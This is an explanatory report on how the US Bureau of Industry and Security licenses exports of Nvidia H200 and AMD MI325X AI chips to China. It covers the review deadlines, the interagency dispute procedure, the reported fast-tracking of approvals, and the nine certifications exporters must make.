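# US Export Licences for Advanced AI Chips to China: How Review Works, How Fast It Went and Who May Buy

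## The chips, the licensing office and the change of policy

Since December 2025 the United States has been willing to license sales of some advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to companies in China, chiefly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. For the three years before that, its policy was to refuse nearly all exports of chips this powerful to China, because officials expected them to serve the Chinese armed forces and security services. Officials now judge each application individually, so the outcome depends much more on who reviews it and how.

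The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides those applications, and its conduct became a public issue in November 2026. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Three people with knowledge of the matter described the pressure, and two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. On the same day, 19 November, a House committee released data on the licences.

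Judging the licences means asking whether the review followed the prescribed procedure, whether it went too fast, and which Chinese firms may buy the chips. Each question needs a separate answer, because officials can complete every required step quickly, or take months and still approve a buyer the rules exclude.

### AI accelerators and the reasons for controlling them

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind AI models. Training a model (adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data) and running it both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these multiplications at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia pioneered them for video games and, as Fortune (2025) reported, became the dominant supplier of the processors behind services such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini. Developers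 of the largest models link thousands of these chips in data centres, so the number of chips a company can buy matters as well as the speed of each one.

The H200, released in 2023, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that now make up most of the company's system shipments. In its quarterly report to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) also said that Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, had begun production shipments, which puts the H200 two generations behind the newest product. The H200 remains a powerful chip for training and running advanced models, and the US government still does not allow Blackwell sales to China.

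The United States first restricted this class of chip in October 2022, citing military and human-rights reasons. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. BIS wrote that China was also using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens. It did not dispute that the chips also have many ordinary commercial uses.

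China pursues a strategy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between its defence industry and civilian research and commerce. BIS argued in the 2022 rule, in a passage on American support for Chinese chip-making, that this strategy made it harder to tell which items were meant for restricted uses, and so weakened controls that depend on knowing the use. For accelerators, it responded with a control on the chip itself that applied to all of China, whoever the buyer was.

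Under the later policy of case-by-case licensing, reviewers have to separate acceptable Chinese buyers from unacceptable ones, which is close to the task BIS described in 2022 as increasingly hard. That doesn't make it impossible, but a reviewer needs good information about the buyer and enough time to examine it.

### What BIS does and what a licence is

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations, the federal rules for exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. The office decides which items to control, rules on licence applications, restricts particular foreign companies and investigates violations. Its mission statement, beneath the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits it to "national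 security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Those objectives can conflict in a large chip sale to China.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy help BIS review licence applications, and other parts of the government sometimes direct its rulemaking. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026.

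An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer for a stated use, usually with conditions and a maximum quantity. The exporter applies for the licence and must vouch for the facts in the application, including facts about the buyer that the exporter may know only second-hand.

In January 2026 the United States changed the standard by which officials judge applications to export the H200 to China. Exporters still need a licence to send the chip there, and shipping one without a licence is still a violation, although people often describe the change as though it had lifted the control.

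The old standard was a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. Approval is legally possible, but most companies will not put much effort into an application they expect to lose.

H200 applications are reviewed case by case, which means officials weigh the facts of each one with no presumption for or against approval. BIS had already used this standard in its 2022 rule for chip-making items going to factories in China whose owners were based in the United States or certain partner countries. The factors it named were the level of the technology, the factory's customers and its compliance plans. A third, more lenient standard is the presumption of approval, which BIS adopted in 2023 for advanced-chip exports to some other countries, where it wanted to monitor the trade more than to stop it.

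The choice of standard affects how many companies apply as well as how many succeed. When BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review, it estimated that it would receive 100 more applications a year, because it expected exporters to be more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Case-by-case review also makes a large practical difference to officials, who must resolve doubts in cases that they could refuse without much inquiry under a presumption of denial.

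### From the 2022 controls to the sale of the H200

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, and the part covering accelerators took effect two weeks later. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the controls as limiting China's ability to buy high-end chips and to make its own.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed several gaps. The first rule had identified restricted chips by both their processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. A designer could therefore keep most of the processing power, slow the connections and stay outside the control. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the changes. BIS dropped connection speed from the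 test and added a limit on "performance density" to prevent further workarounds. It also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the control by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

Nvidia responded to the controls with the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, which for a time it could sell there without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip (Nvidia, 2025).

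The government then changed course, signalling in July that it would allow H20 sales again and granting licences for certain Chinese customers in August. The administration also wanted 15% of the proceeds, but at the end of August Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring this, as Fortune (2025) reported. She thought that $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s might ship in the following quarter if "geopolitical" problems eased. Most did not ship, and Nvidia's annual report put its total revenue under those licences at about $60 million.

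The H20 episode is a useful precedent because it introduced the idea of a payment to the government in connection with licensed sales. It also showed that a company can hold a licence and still be far from delivering chips.

### The December 2025 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* quotes his social media post: "$25% will be paid to the United States of America." The decision followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

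Trump's reasons were economic. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying that the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the new rule, Kessler argued that controls should evolve with technology, and that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. His argument depends on those conditions working, but not on the H200 being militarily harmless.

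BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with a rule titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule grants case-by-case review to chips below two limits. The first is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, which combines a chip's operations per second with the bit length of the numbers it handles. The second is a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the MI325X fall below both limits, and all chips that do can be called "H200-class". The exporter must also certify facts about American supply, the buyer's security and independent testing. An application that includes neither this certification nor a commitment to supply it before export remains subject to the presumption of denial.

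Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in a third country, or if the chips travel to China directly from outside the United States.

That last restriction helps explain how the government collects its 25%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. To qualify under the rule, they must first enter the United States for laboratory testing, which makes them subject to an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance in parallel with the licensing change. Nvidia told its shareholders that the inspection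 requirement would expose every H200 under the programme to a 25% tariff. Legally, the payment is an import duty that Nvidia owes, although press accounts often call it a cut of the company's sales.

### Licences, shipments and the halt

The government granted Nvidia its first H200 licence in February 2026, covering small amounts for specific customers in China. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy, but no chips had arrived. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun and that the number so far was "very few", as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

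Sales then rose quickly. On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, announced that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had by then restricted H200 imports.

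Two days later BIS's remote-access rule came into force. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster described American policy since 2022 as a progressive expansion of controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The new rule fits that description because it restricts a way for Chinese companies to use American chips without importing them, whereas the H200 decision loosened controls.

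## The steps and deadlines of an interagency licence review

When an exporter applies to BIS for an H200 licence, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each recommend a decision. If the departments disagree, Commerce decides first, and it can approve a sale that all three of the others oppose. Any of them can then appeal, first to two higher bodies in which Commerce has one vote of four, and finally to the President. The rules allow 90 days for the whole process, not counting some delays.

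### The legal basis

The procedure rests on an Act of Congress, an executive order and a BIS regulation. The most general of these, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires the Secretary of Commerce to run a licensing procedure in which "appropriate Federal agencies" participate "as appropriate", and to make decisions quickly. Congress also said that a review should generally take 30 days and that licensing should be consistent with Executive Order 12981, but it did so in "sense of Congress" provisions, which do not bind officials.

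Under the Act, BIS must deny an export that would have a significant negative impact on the US defence industrial base, and it cannot charge a fee for processing an application. The ban on fees may help explain why the government collects its 25% on H200 sales as an import tariff.

The detailed steps come from Executive Order 12981, which President Bill Clinton issued in December 1995 and amended in 1996 and 1999. BIS wrote the same steps into its regulations, with some additions. The version of BIS's *Part 750* current on 1 March 2026 has the same main deadlines and voting rules as the amended order.

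The 90-day limit comes from the order and the regulation, so a president could change it without new legislation. People often call the limit statutory. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the Washington think tank CSIS, Philip Luck and Kate Koren wrote that the 2018 Act codified the order, but Congress did not codify it.

Outsiders have little chance of enforcing the procedure in court. Clinton's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Act's section on administrative procedure also exempts most export-control decisions from the general law under which people challenge federal agencies. If BIS skips a step, officials in the other departments are best placed to object, followed by Congress.

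### From filing to the departments' recommendations

BIS first registers the application by entering it in its electronic processing system. The 90 days run from the registration date, not from the day the exporter submitted the form. BIS must register complete applications promptly. If defects prevent registration and BIS cannot reach the exporter to correct them, it returns the application unregistered.

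BIS then has nine days for its initial screening. It asks for missing information, checks that the exporter has classified the product correctly, and returns the application if the export needs no licence. Its own review should cover the product, the intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within the nine days, it should approve the application, tell the exporter that it intends to deny it, or refer it to the other departments with its analysis. It must refer the application to all of them at the same time.

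Defense, State and Energy each have the authority to review any application, unless the department has told BIS that it does not need to see that type. BIS calls this a "Delegation of Authority". Part 750 encourages BIS to decide applications without referral where possible, but without a delegation from Defense, BIS cannot decide that a chip sale is too routine for Defense to examine.

Each department has ten days from the referral to identify missing information, which BIS must then request from the exporter. The department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. Time spent waiting for the exporter's answers does not count. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statutory and regulatory provisions that support them.

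If a department sends no recommendation within 30 days, or objects without giving its reasons and their legal basis, the rules treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides. "No objection" in a licensing record can therefore mean that Defense studied the buyer and was satisfied, or that it ran out of time. An auditor would need to see the recommendation to know which.

Thirty days may be too short if reviewers lack information, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they sometimes do. BIS prepares background reports on foreign companies, assessing the risk that the companies will misuse or divert American goods. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS kept these reports on a classified website that only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff could open, and did not upload them to the system it used to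 refer applications. Energy officials said they were not always aware that a report on a buyer existed. This problem is particularly serious for case-by-case review, where the decision depends heavily on who the buyer is. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to improve access.

Officials also told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial to trigger the dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. A count of Defense's objections may therefore overstate how often Defense wanted BIS to refuse a sale, and an objection that Defense later dropped does not show that anyone pressured the department.

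Four standing interagency groups help with specialised applications, covering missiles, nuclear items, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. None specialises in AI chips, but a chip application could go to the nuclear group, for example, if there were nuclear-weapons concerns about the buyer.

### Delays that do not count towards the 90 days

The 90 days are calendar days, but a review can lawfully last longer because some delays are not counted. For example, the count stops when the exporter agrees to a delay, perhaps while it answers questions or negotiates conditions. It can also stop for a pre-licence check, in which officials confirm the buyer's identity and reliability before BIS decides. To stop the count, officials must request the check within five days of deciding they need it and complete their analysis of the results within five days.

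The count also stops while the United States seeks a formal assurance from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the goods, if BIS would otherwise have to reject the application. BIS has five days to ask the State Department to obtain the assurance, State has ten days to approach the foreign government, and BIS must issue the licence within five days of receiving the assurance. Consultations with other governments and certain notices to Congress can also stop the count, but they mostly concern other kinds of export.

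Of these exceptions, pre-licence checks are the most relevant to H200 sales, because they let BIS test what the exporter has written about its customer. If the Chinese government or the buyer prevents a check, BIS must consider that in its decision. But BIS rarely does these checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 54 pre-licence checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 30,500 applications processed in calendar year 2025. The other 1,786 checks that BIS completed that fiscal year took place after the goods had shipped.

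Days spent waiting for a policy decision inside BIS count toward the review limit. Yet several exporters told CSIS that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage until its leaders gave guidance. CSIS received substantive answers from 31 exporters between January and March 2026. Of those who answered the question about timing, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 22% reported averages within the limit. Firms that listed China as a main market had a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others.

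These figures come from a small sample, and trade associations distributed the survey, so companies with complaints may have been more likely to answer. BIS reported an average of 62 days for 2025. Both findings can be correct, because the BIS average covers every kind of export, while about two-thirds of the surveyed firms were in the semiconductor industry. In a July 2026 letter to BIS, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) also cited reports that routine applications were waiting indefinitely.

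Neither the order nor Part 750 specifies what happens if the 90 days run out without a decision. The application stays pending and the exporter does not receive a licence by default, which in practice favours opponents of the sale.

### How a disagreement moves up

If the departments disagree about whether to approve an application or which conditions to attach, the dispute goes to the Operating Committee. It can then go through three further levels, as Part 750 and the amended order in the U.S. Code set out.

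| Level | Who takes part | How it decides | Time to decide | Next appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | A chair whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints; representatives of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The chair decides alone | 14 days after the deadline for recommendations | Any department that disagrees, within 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of Commerce (chair), State, Defense and Energy | Majority vote | 11 days after receiving the appeal | Any dissenting department, within 5 days |
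| Export Administration Review Board | Secretaries of Commerce (chair), State, Defense and Energy | Majority vote | 11 days after receiving the appeal | Any dissenting department, within 5 days |
| President | The President | The President decides alone | No deadline | None |

The 90-day limit is the sum of these periods. The initial screening takes up to nine days and the departments' review up to another 30. The Operating Committee then has 14 days. The remaining 37 days are the three five-day appeal periods and the two 11-day voting periods. A dispute that uses all the available time therefore reaches the President on the ninetieth day.

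Commerce has the most power in the Operating Committee. It supplies the chair and one of the four departmental representatives. The chair must consider the departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) send non-voting representatives. The exporter may present information in person at an open session.

As an exception, the committee can vote on some matters. The amended order requires a majority decision for commercial communications satellites and certain jet-engine technology that the government moved from the munitions list to the Commerce list. The 2018 Act added that the committee may decide matters relating to "emerging or foundational technology" by majority vote. Even if an H200 counted as such a technology, the word "may" would leave the vote optional. In June 2026, *Review of Interagency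 Dispute Resolution Process* by the Georgia congressman Rich McCormick (2026) proposed changing "may" to "shall" and extending the rule to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must submit any appeal of an Operating Committee decision in writing within five days and cite its basis in both the statute and the regulations. The licensing staff who know the case cannot appeal themselves, so they have to persuade a senior political appointee that one chip sale justifies a dispute with Commerce.

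At the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, Commerce no longer has a special position. An assistant secretary of Commerce chairs the meeting but has one vote, like State, Defense and Energy. A majority is three of the four votes, and neither the order nor the regulation has a rule for a two-two tie.

An appeal from there goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the four cabinet secretaries, and requires a letter from the head of the dissenting department. The Secretary of Commerce can also call a meeting on his own initiative within the same five days. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the CIA attend without a vote.

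Under a separate part of the order, the Secretary of Commerce must also refer a licensing matter to the Board if another Board member or the head of any other interested department asks. The Board then makes recommendations to the Secretary of Commerce. A defence secretary worried about H200 sales in general could therefore raise the matter there without waiting for an appeal on one application.

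The last appeal goes to the President, who announced the H200 sales. An appeal about a particular H200 buyer might still succeed, but one that amounted to an argument against selling the chip at all would probably fail.

### The possible outcomes

BIS may approve an application as filed or with conditions. Either way, the licence covers only the products, uses and parties described in the application, up to a set quantity and dollar value. It normally lasts four years. Conditions might restrict who can receive the goods or require the buyer to send reports. The exporter must inform the other parties of the conditions that apply to them, and is responsible for proper use of the licence.

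If the exporter obtained a licence with a false or misleading statement, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can stop a shipment already on its way.

BIS refuses a licence in two stages. It sends the exporter a notice of "intent to deny" within five days of its decision. The notice explains the legal basis, gives the specific reasons as far as national security allows, and describes any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the exporter that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the date of the notice, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

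BIS can also return an application without action, which is neither an approval nor a denial. It does this when it cannot correct a defect that is crucial to processing the application. The exporter may fix the problem and apply again, but BIS treats the new filing as a separate application and restarts the count of days. An eight-month wait across two filings can therefore appear in the data as two four-month reviews. Approval rates also look higher if an analyst leaves returned applications out of the total.

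### An example: Defense objects and Commerce wants to approve

Suppose an exporter applies to sell 5,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud-computing company. Defense believes the company rents computing power to a military university. Commerce wants to approve the sale on condition that the university gets no access to the chips. State agrees with Commerce, and Energy does not reply to the referral. Everyone takes as long as the rules allow, and the exporter needs 12 days to answer a question from Defense.

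| Day of review | Calendar day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | BIS registers the application. |
| 9 | 9 | BIS refers it to Defense, State and Energy. |
| 15 | 15 | Defense asks for a list of the buyer's main customers. The count stops. |
| 15 | 27 | Defense receives the list. The count resumes. |
| 39 | 51 | Recommendations are due. Defense recommends denial and State recommends approval. Energy's silence counts as no objection. |
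| 53 | 65 | The Operating Committee chair decides to approve the sale with Commerce's condition. |
| 58 | 70 | An assistant secretary of Defense appeals in writing. |
| 69 | 81 | The Advisory Committee votes three to one for approval, with Energy joining Commerce and State. |
| 74 | 86 | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the Review Board. |
| 85 | 97 | The Board votes three to one for approval. |
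| 90 | 102 | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the President. |

The review has taken 102 calendar days, and no one has missed a deadline. Someone who knew only the filing date and the outcome would probably think it was late.

Most disputes can end earlier. If Defense does not appeal by day 58, the chair's decision becomes final and BIS can issue the licence, even if Defense still opposes the sale. If Defense misses the day 39 deadline, its objection has no formal effect and the Operating Committee has no dispute to settle.

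If State and Energy shared Defense's concerns, the chair could still approve the sale alone. But on appeal Commerce would lose the vote three to one in the Advisory Committee, and probably again at the Review Board, where the secretaries of the same departments vote. Commerce would then need the President to overrule the other three departments.

The review could also go much faster, because nearly all of these periods are maximums. BIS could refer the application on the first day and receive all three recommendations by the sixth, and the chair could decide on the seventh. If Defense did not appeal, that decision would become final on the twelfth. BIS could therefore lawfully grant a licence in 12 days over Defense's objection, though the agencies might not have examined the buyer carefully in that time.

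### Approving over an objection, and bypassing the procedure

Commerce can lawfully approve a sale over another department's objection if the Operating Committee chair made the decision and the objecting department either did not appeal in time or lost its appeals. BIS's leaders may also tell staff to work faster, and may try to persuade other departments to withdraw an objection or accept conditions instead.

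BIS would be bypassing the procedure if it did any of the following:

- issued a licence without referring the application to a department that had not delegated its review
- treated a department as silent before its 30 days were over
- approved a disputed application without sending it to the Operating Committee
- issued the licence during the five days allowed for an appeal, or while an appeal was pending
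- went ahead after losing a majority vote that neither the Board nor the President had reversed

Stanciuc relayed an account that Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. This could describe either a lawful override or a bypass of the review. To tell which, an investigator would need the date of each referral and recommendation, the chair's decision, and the date BIS issued the licence.

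The order gives Kessler, as under secretary, no seat on any of the committees. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Operating Committee's chair, and an assistant secretary leads the committee above it. Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals written before the 2024 election, recommended giving the under secretary the lead in these disputes instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025).

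Kessler would break the rules if he told a licensing officer to issue a disputed licence without going to the committee. It is less clear whether telling the chair how to decide would also break them. The order refers to the chair's decision as "his or her decision", which suggests some independence. But it also leaves final authority over licences with the Secretary of Commerce, who can delegate it, and does not forbid a superior from instructing the chair.

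BIS can also remove licence conditions after the departments have agreed to them in the Operating Committee. Defense officials gave GAO what they said were seven examples, involving buyers in several countries, including China. BIS acknowledged removing conditions in five of them. It told GAO that in three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that in two they concerned products or uses that were not part of the sale.

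BIS may have been right that those conditions were unnecessary. It relied on a memorandum it had written in 2014 to discourage redundant conditions. But Defense said both sides understood that the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove conditions without consultation, and Defense discovered the changes only when it looked up old licences as precedents. A department that withdraws its objection in return for a condition needs to know that the condition will be in the licence. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the departments before changing conditions they had proposed.

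### Whether Commerce should decide

Clinton wanted a faster and more predictable system. In *Administration of Export Controls*, a message to Congress, Clinton (1995) described the order as a way to make licensing "more efficient and transparent for exporters" while protecting national security. Giving one official the first decision on disputes serves that aim, because BIS handles tens of thousands of applications a year and senior officials in four departments could not meet to vote on every disagreement about a machine part or a software licence.

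In the CSIS survey, 54% of respondents said that they had lost business or contracts because of slow licensing. The strongest argument for Commerce, though, is that any department that disagrees with the chair's decision can appeal to a body where Commerce can lose. In a House debate in March 2024, printed in the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Susan Wild, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, argued that each department could already block a decision by escalating it. She saw this as a source of delay and wanted fewer escalations.

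Critics reply that the right to appeal matters less in practice than on paper. McCormick said in the same debate that the chair usually rules without calling a vote, and most often in favour of Commerce. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded from a review that BIS "routinely ignores key input" from the security departments, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90 Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*. His review also objected that the Operating Committee's strict timetable undermined the other departments' contributions, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* reported that he criticised the five-day period for an appeal.

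The statistics that critics cite are weaker than they sound. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* reported that McCaul's review found a 60% increase in Operating Committee decisions without consensus between fiscal years 2017 and 2019. McCormick was wrong to tell the House that Commerce had therefore ignored everyone else "60 percent of the time", because a 60% increase does not show how common such decisions were. A decision without consensus is also not necessarily an approval that Defense opposed, since the chair might have sided with Defense against State.

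McCormick said that in more than 10% of cases, the chair appeared to take a position that only one other member of the committee supported. That member may often have been Commerce's own representative. The figure does not show how many of those decisions the other departments appealed, or how the appeals ended.

GAO's findings about information seem to me the better argument for the critics, because they do not depend on Commerce acting in bad faith. A department that has not seen the background report on a buyer may not know that it has grounds to object, and neither a right of appeal nor a stronger vote would solve that problem.

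Majority voting in the Operating Committee would also give Defense less power than advocates of voting sometimes imply. In the example of the cloud-computing company, Defense would have lost the vote there as well. Voting would restrain Commerce mainly when the other departments agreed with one another. A veto would let Defense stop a sale on its own, but any department with a veto could also block exports that the other three considered harmless.

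## What an application to sell H200-class chips to China must prove

Officials depend heavily on what the exporter tells them, whichever department prevails in a dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule says an exporter of H200-class chips must make nine certifications about the chips, American supply, the Chinese buyer and the buyer's customers. If the exporter makes all nine, the presumption of denial no longer applies, but officials can still refuse the licence or attach conditions.

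Commerce points to these requirements when critics question its approvals. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes the department's statement that the rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who questioned whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review". Both could be right, because Commerce was describing what exporters must submit and McGuire was asking what officials did with it. The exporter must produce data on some points but only has to pass on what the buyer has told it on others.

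### The nine certifications

| Subject | What the exporter must supply | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and US sales | Five technical measurements, any changes to them, and the number of units shipped to US customers | The testing lab for most measurements; BIS for sales |
| American supply | Data showing that the exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity | BIS, from order books and manufacturing contracts |
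| Volume cap | Evidence that exports to China stay within half of US shipments | BIS, from sales and customs records |
| Military and other banned uses | A confirmation that no banned use or party is involved | BIS and the other departments, partly from intelligence |
| Know-your-customer procedures | The buyer's description of how it screens its customers | BIS, by questioning or visiting the buyer |
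| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers in or from eight places, including China | BIS and the other departments |
| Cloud services | Verification that the provider will respect limits on access and on trained models | BIS, with the provider's cooperation |
| Physical security | A description of security at the buyer's site | BIS, by visiting the site |
| Independent testing | The lab's name and address, then its results | The lab itself; BIS |

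BIS wrote that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of these certifications, by any method it considers appropriate. This gives BIS wide discretion to investigate but doesn't commit it to checking any particular item. BIS rarely does pre-licence checks, so it would need to do many more, or use other methods, to verify much about Chinese data centres.

An exporter need only promise the certification when it applies, so the document may arrive after officials have approved the licence. Defense could therefore reach its 30-day deadline without having seen how the buyer screens its customers. The rule is not entirely consistent, because it requires some items, such as the US sales figures, with the application. Auditors should compare the date of each certification with the date the licence was approved.

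BIS expected 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes each. Federal agencies produce such estimates for every form, and this one probably leaves out most of the work of gathering evidence. Even so, 17 minutes seems too little time to describe a buyer's security and cloud customers thoroughly.

The exporter takes a legal risk, since a false statement can void the licence. ArentFox Schiff said the rule adds "certification risk" as well as compliance burdens. That risk gives Nvidia a strong reason to report its own sales accurately, but it protects less against a dishonest buyer. If Nvidia repeats a buyer's lie in good faith, BIS can cancel the licence, but the chips may already be in China.

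### The limits on computing power and memory bandwidth

BIS measures computing power by "total processing performance" (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation that created the 25% tariff, uses the same measure. In its example, a chip can reach a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

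If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The formula excludes gains from "sparsity", a technique that speeds up arithmetic by skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed for the H200 that includes sparsity and is double the speed without it. An applicant could easily use this figure by mistake, which would put the chip well over the limit.

*BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, gives the speeds of the H200 and MI325X. For comparison, the table adds approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications for the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip.

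| Chip | Calculation at 16 bits | TPP (limit: below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit: below 6,500 GB/s) | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| MI325X | 1,300 × 16 | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The B200 fails both tests, and failing either one would exclude it. Memory bandwidth has its own limit because a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, as often happens when running large models.

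Introl's speed for the MI325X is probably rounded down. It gives a TPP of exactly 20,800, but the tariff was designed to include this chip and covers only chips above 20,800. The true TPP must be between 20,800 and the 21,000 limit, so the chip is less than 1% below the limit.

Nvidia has much more room under the TPP limit, which would allow a chip about a third more powerful than the H200. BIS's summary of the rule restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which would exclude all new chips, but the binding text does not repeat that restriction.

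*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* notes that the limits are maximums, so many weaker chips also qualify, and describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. The exporter must report how fast a chip connects to others, but the rule does not cap that speed or the number of chips a buyer may link together. A large enough cluster of H200s can match the total computing power of a smaller cluster of B200s, though it will use more electricity and lose more time to communication between chips.

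### Keeping American customers supplied

The exporter must show that it will not fill Chinese orders if doing so would delay any order from an American customer, including orders that arrive later. This commitment covers all of the exporter's advanced chips. For example, Nvidia would break it if H200 exports delayed its deliveries of Blackwell chips to an American cloud company.

The exporter must also certify that chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could easily meet this requirement by selling existing stock. Certifying new H200 orders would be harder, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell B200 on closely related processes. Nvidia would have to argue that the factory had spare capacity, or that something else, such as a memory shortage, was limiting the supply of Blackwell chips.

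That argument depends on what would have happened without the exports, which BIS cannot observe. The rule's text is not limited to the exporter's own products, so in principle Nvidia must know whether TSMC would have used the capacity for another American customer. BIS can ask for order books and manufacturing contracts, and a sudden increase in American delivery times would be a warning sign. But the rule allows for "normal lead times" without defining them. Customers already wait many months, so a further delay may be hard to attribute to the exports to China.

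Commerce can fairly call this an additional requirement, since applicants did not have to prove it under the old policy. But it is mostly meant to protect American buyers. An exporter could meet it while selling to a buyer that worked for the Chinese military.

### The cap on sales to China

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS said it wanted to prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. BIS measures the limit by number of chips in the rule's introduction, but by combined TPP in the binding text. The two measures give the same result for a single model with unchanged specifications.

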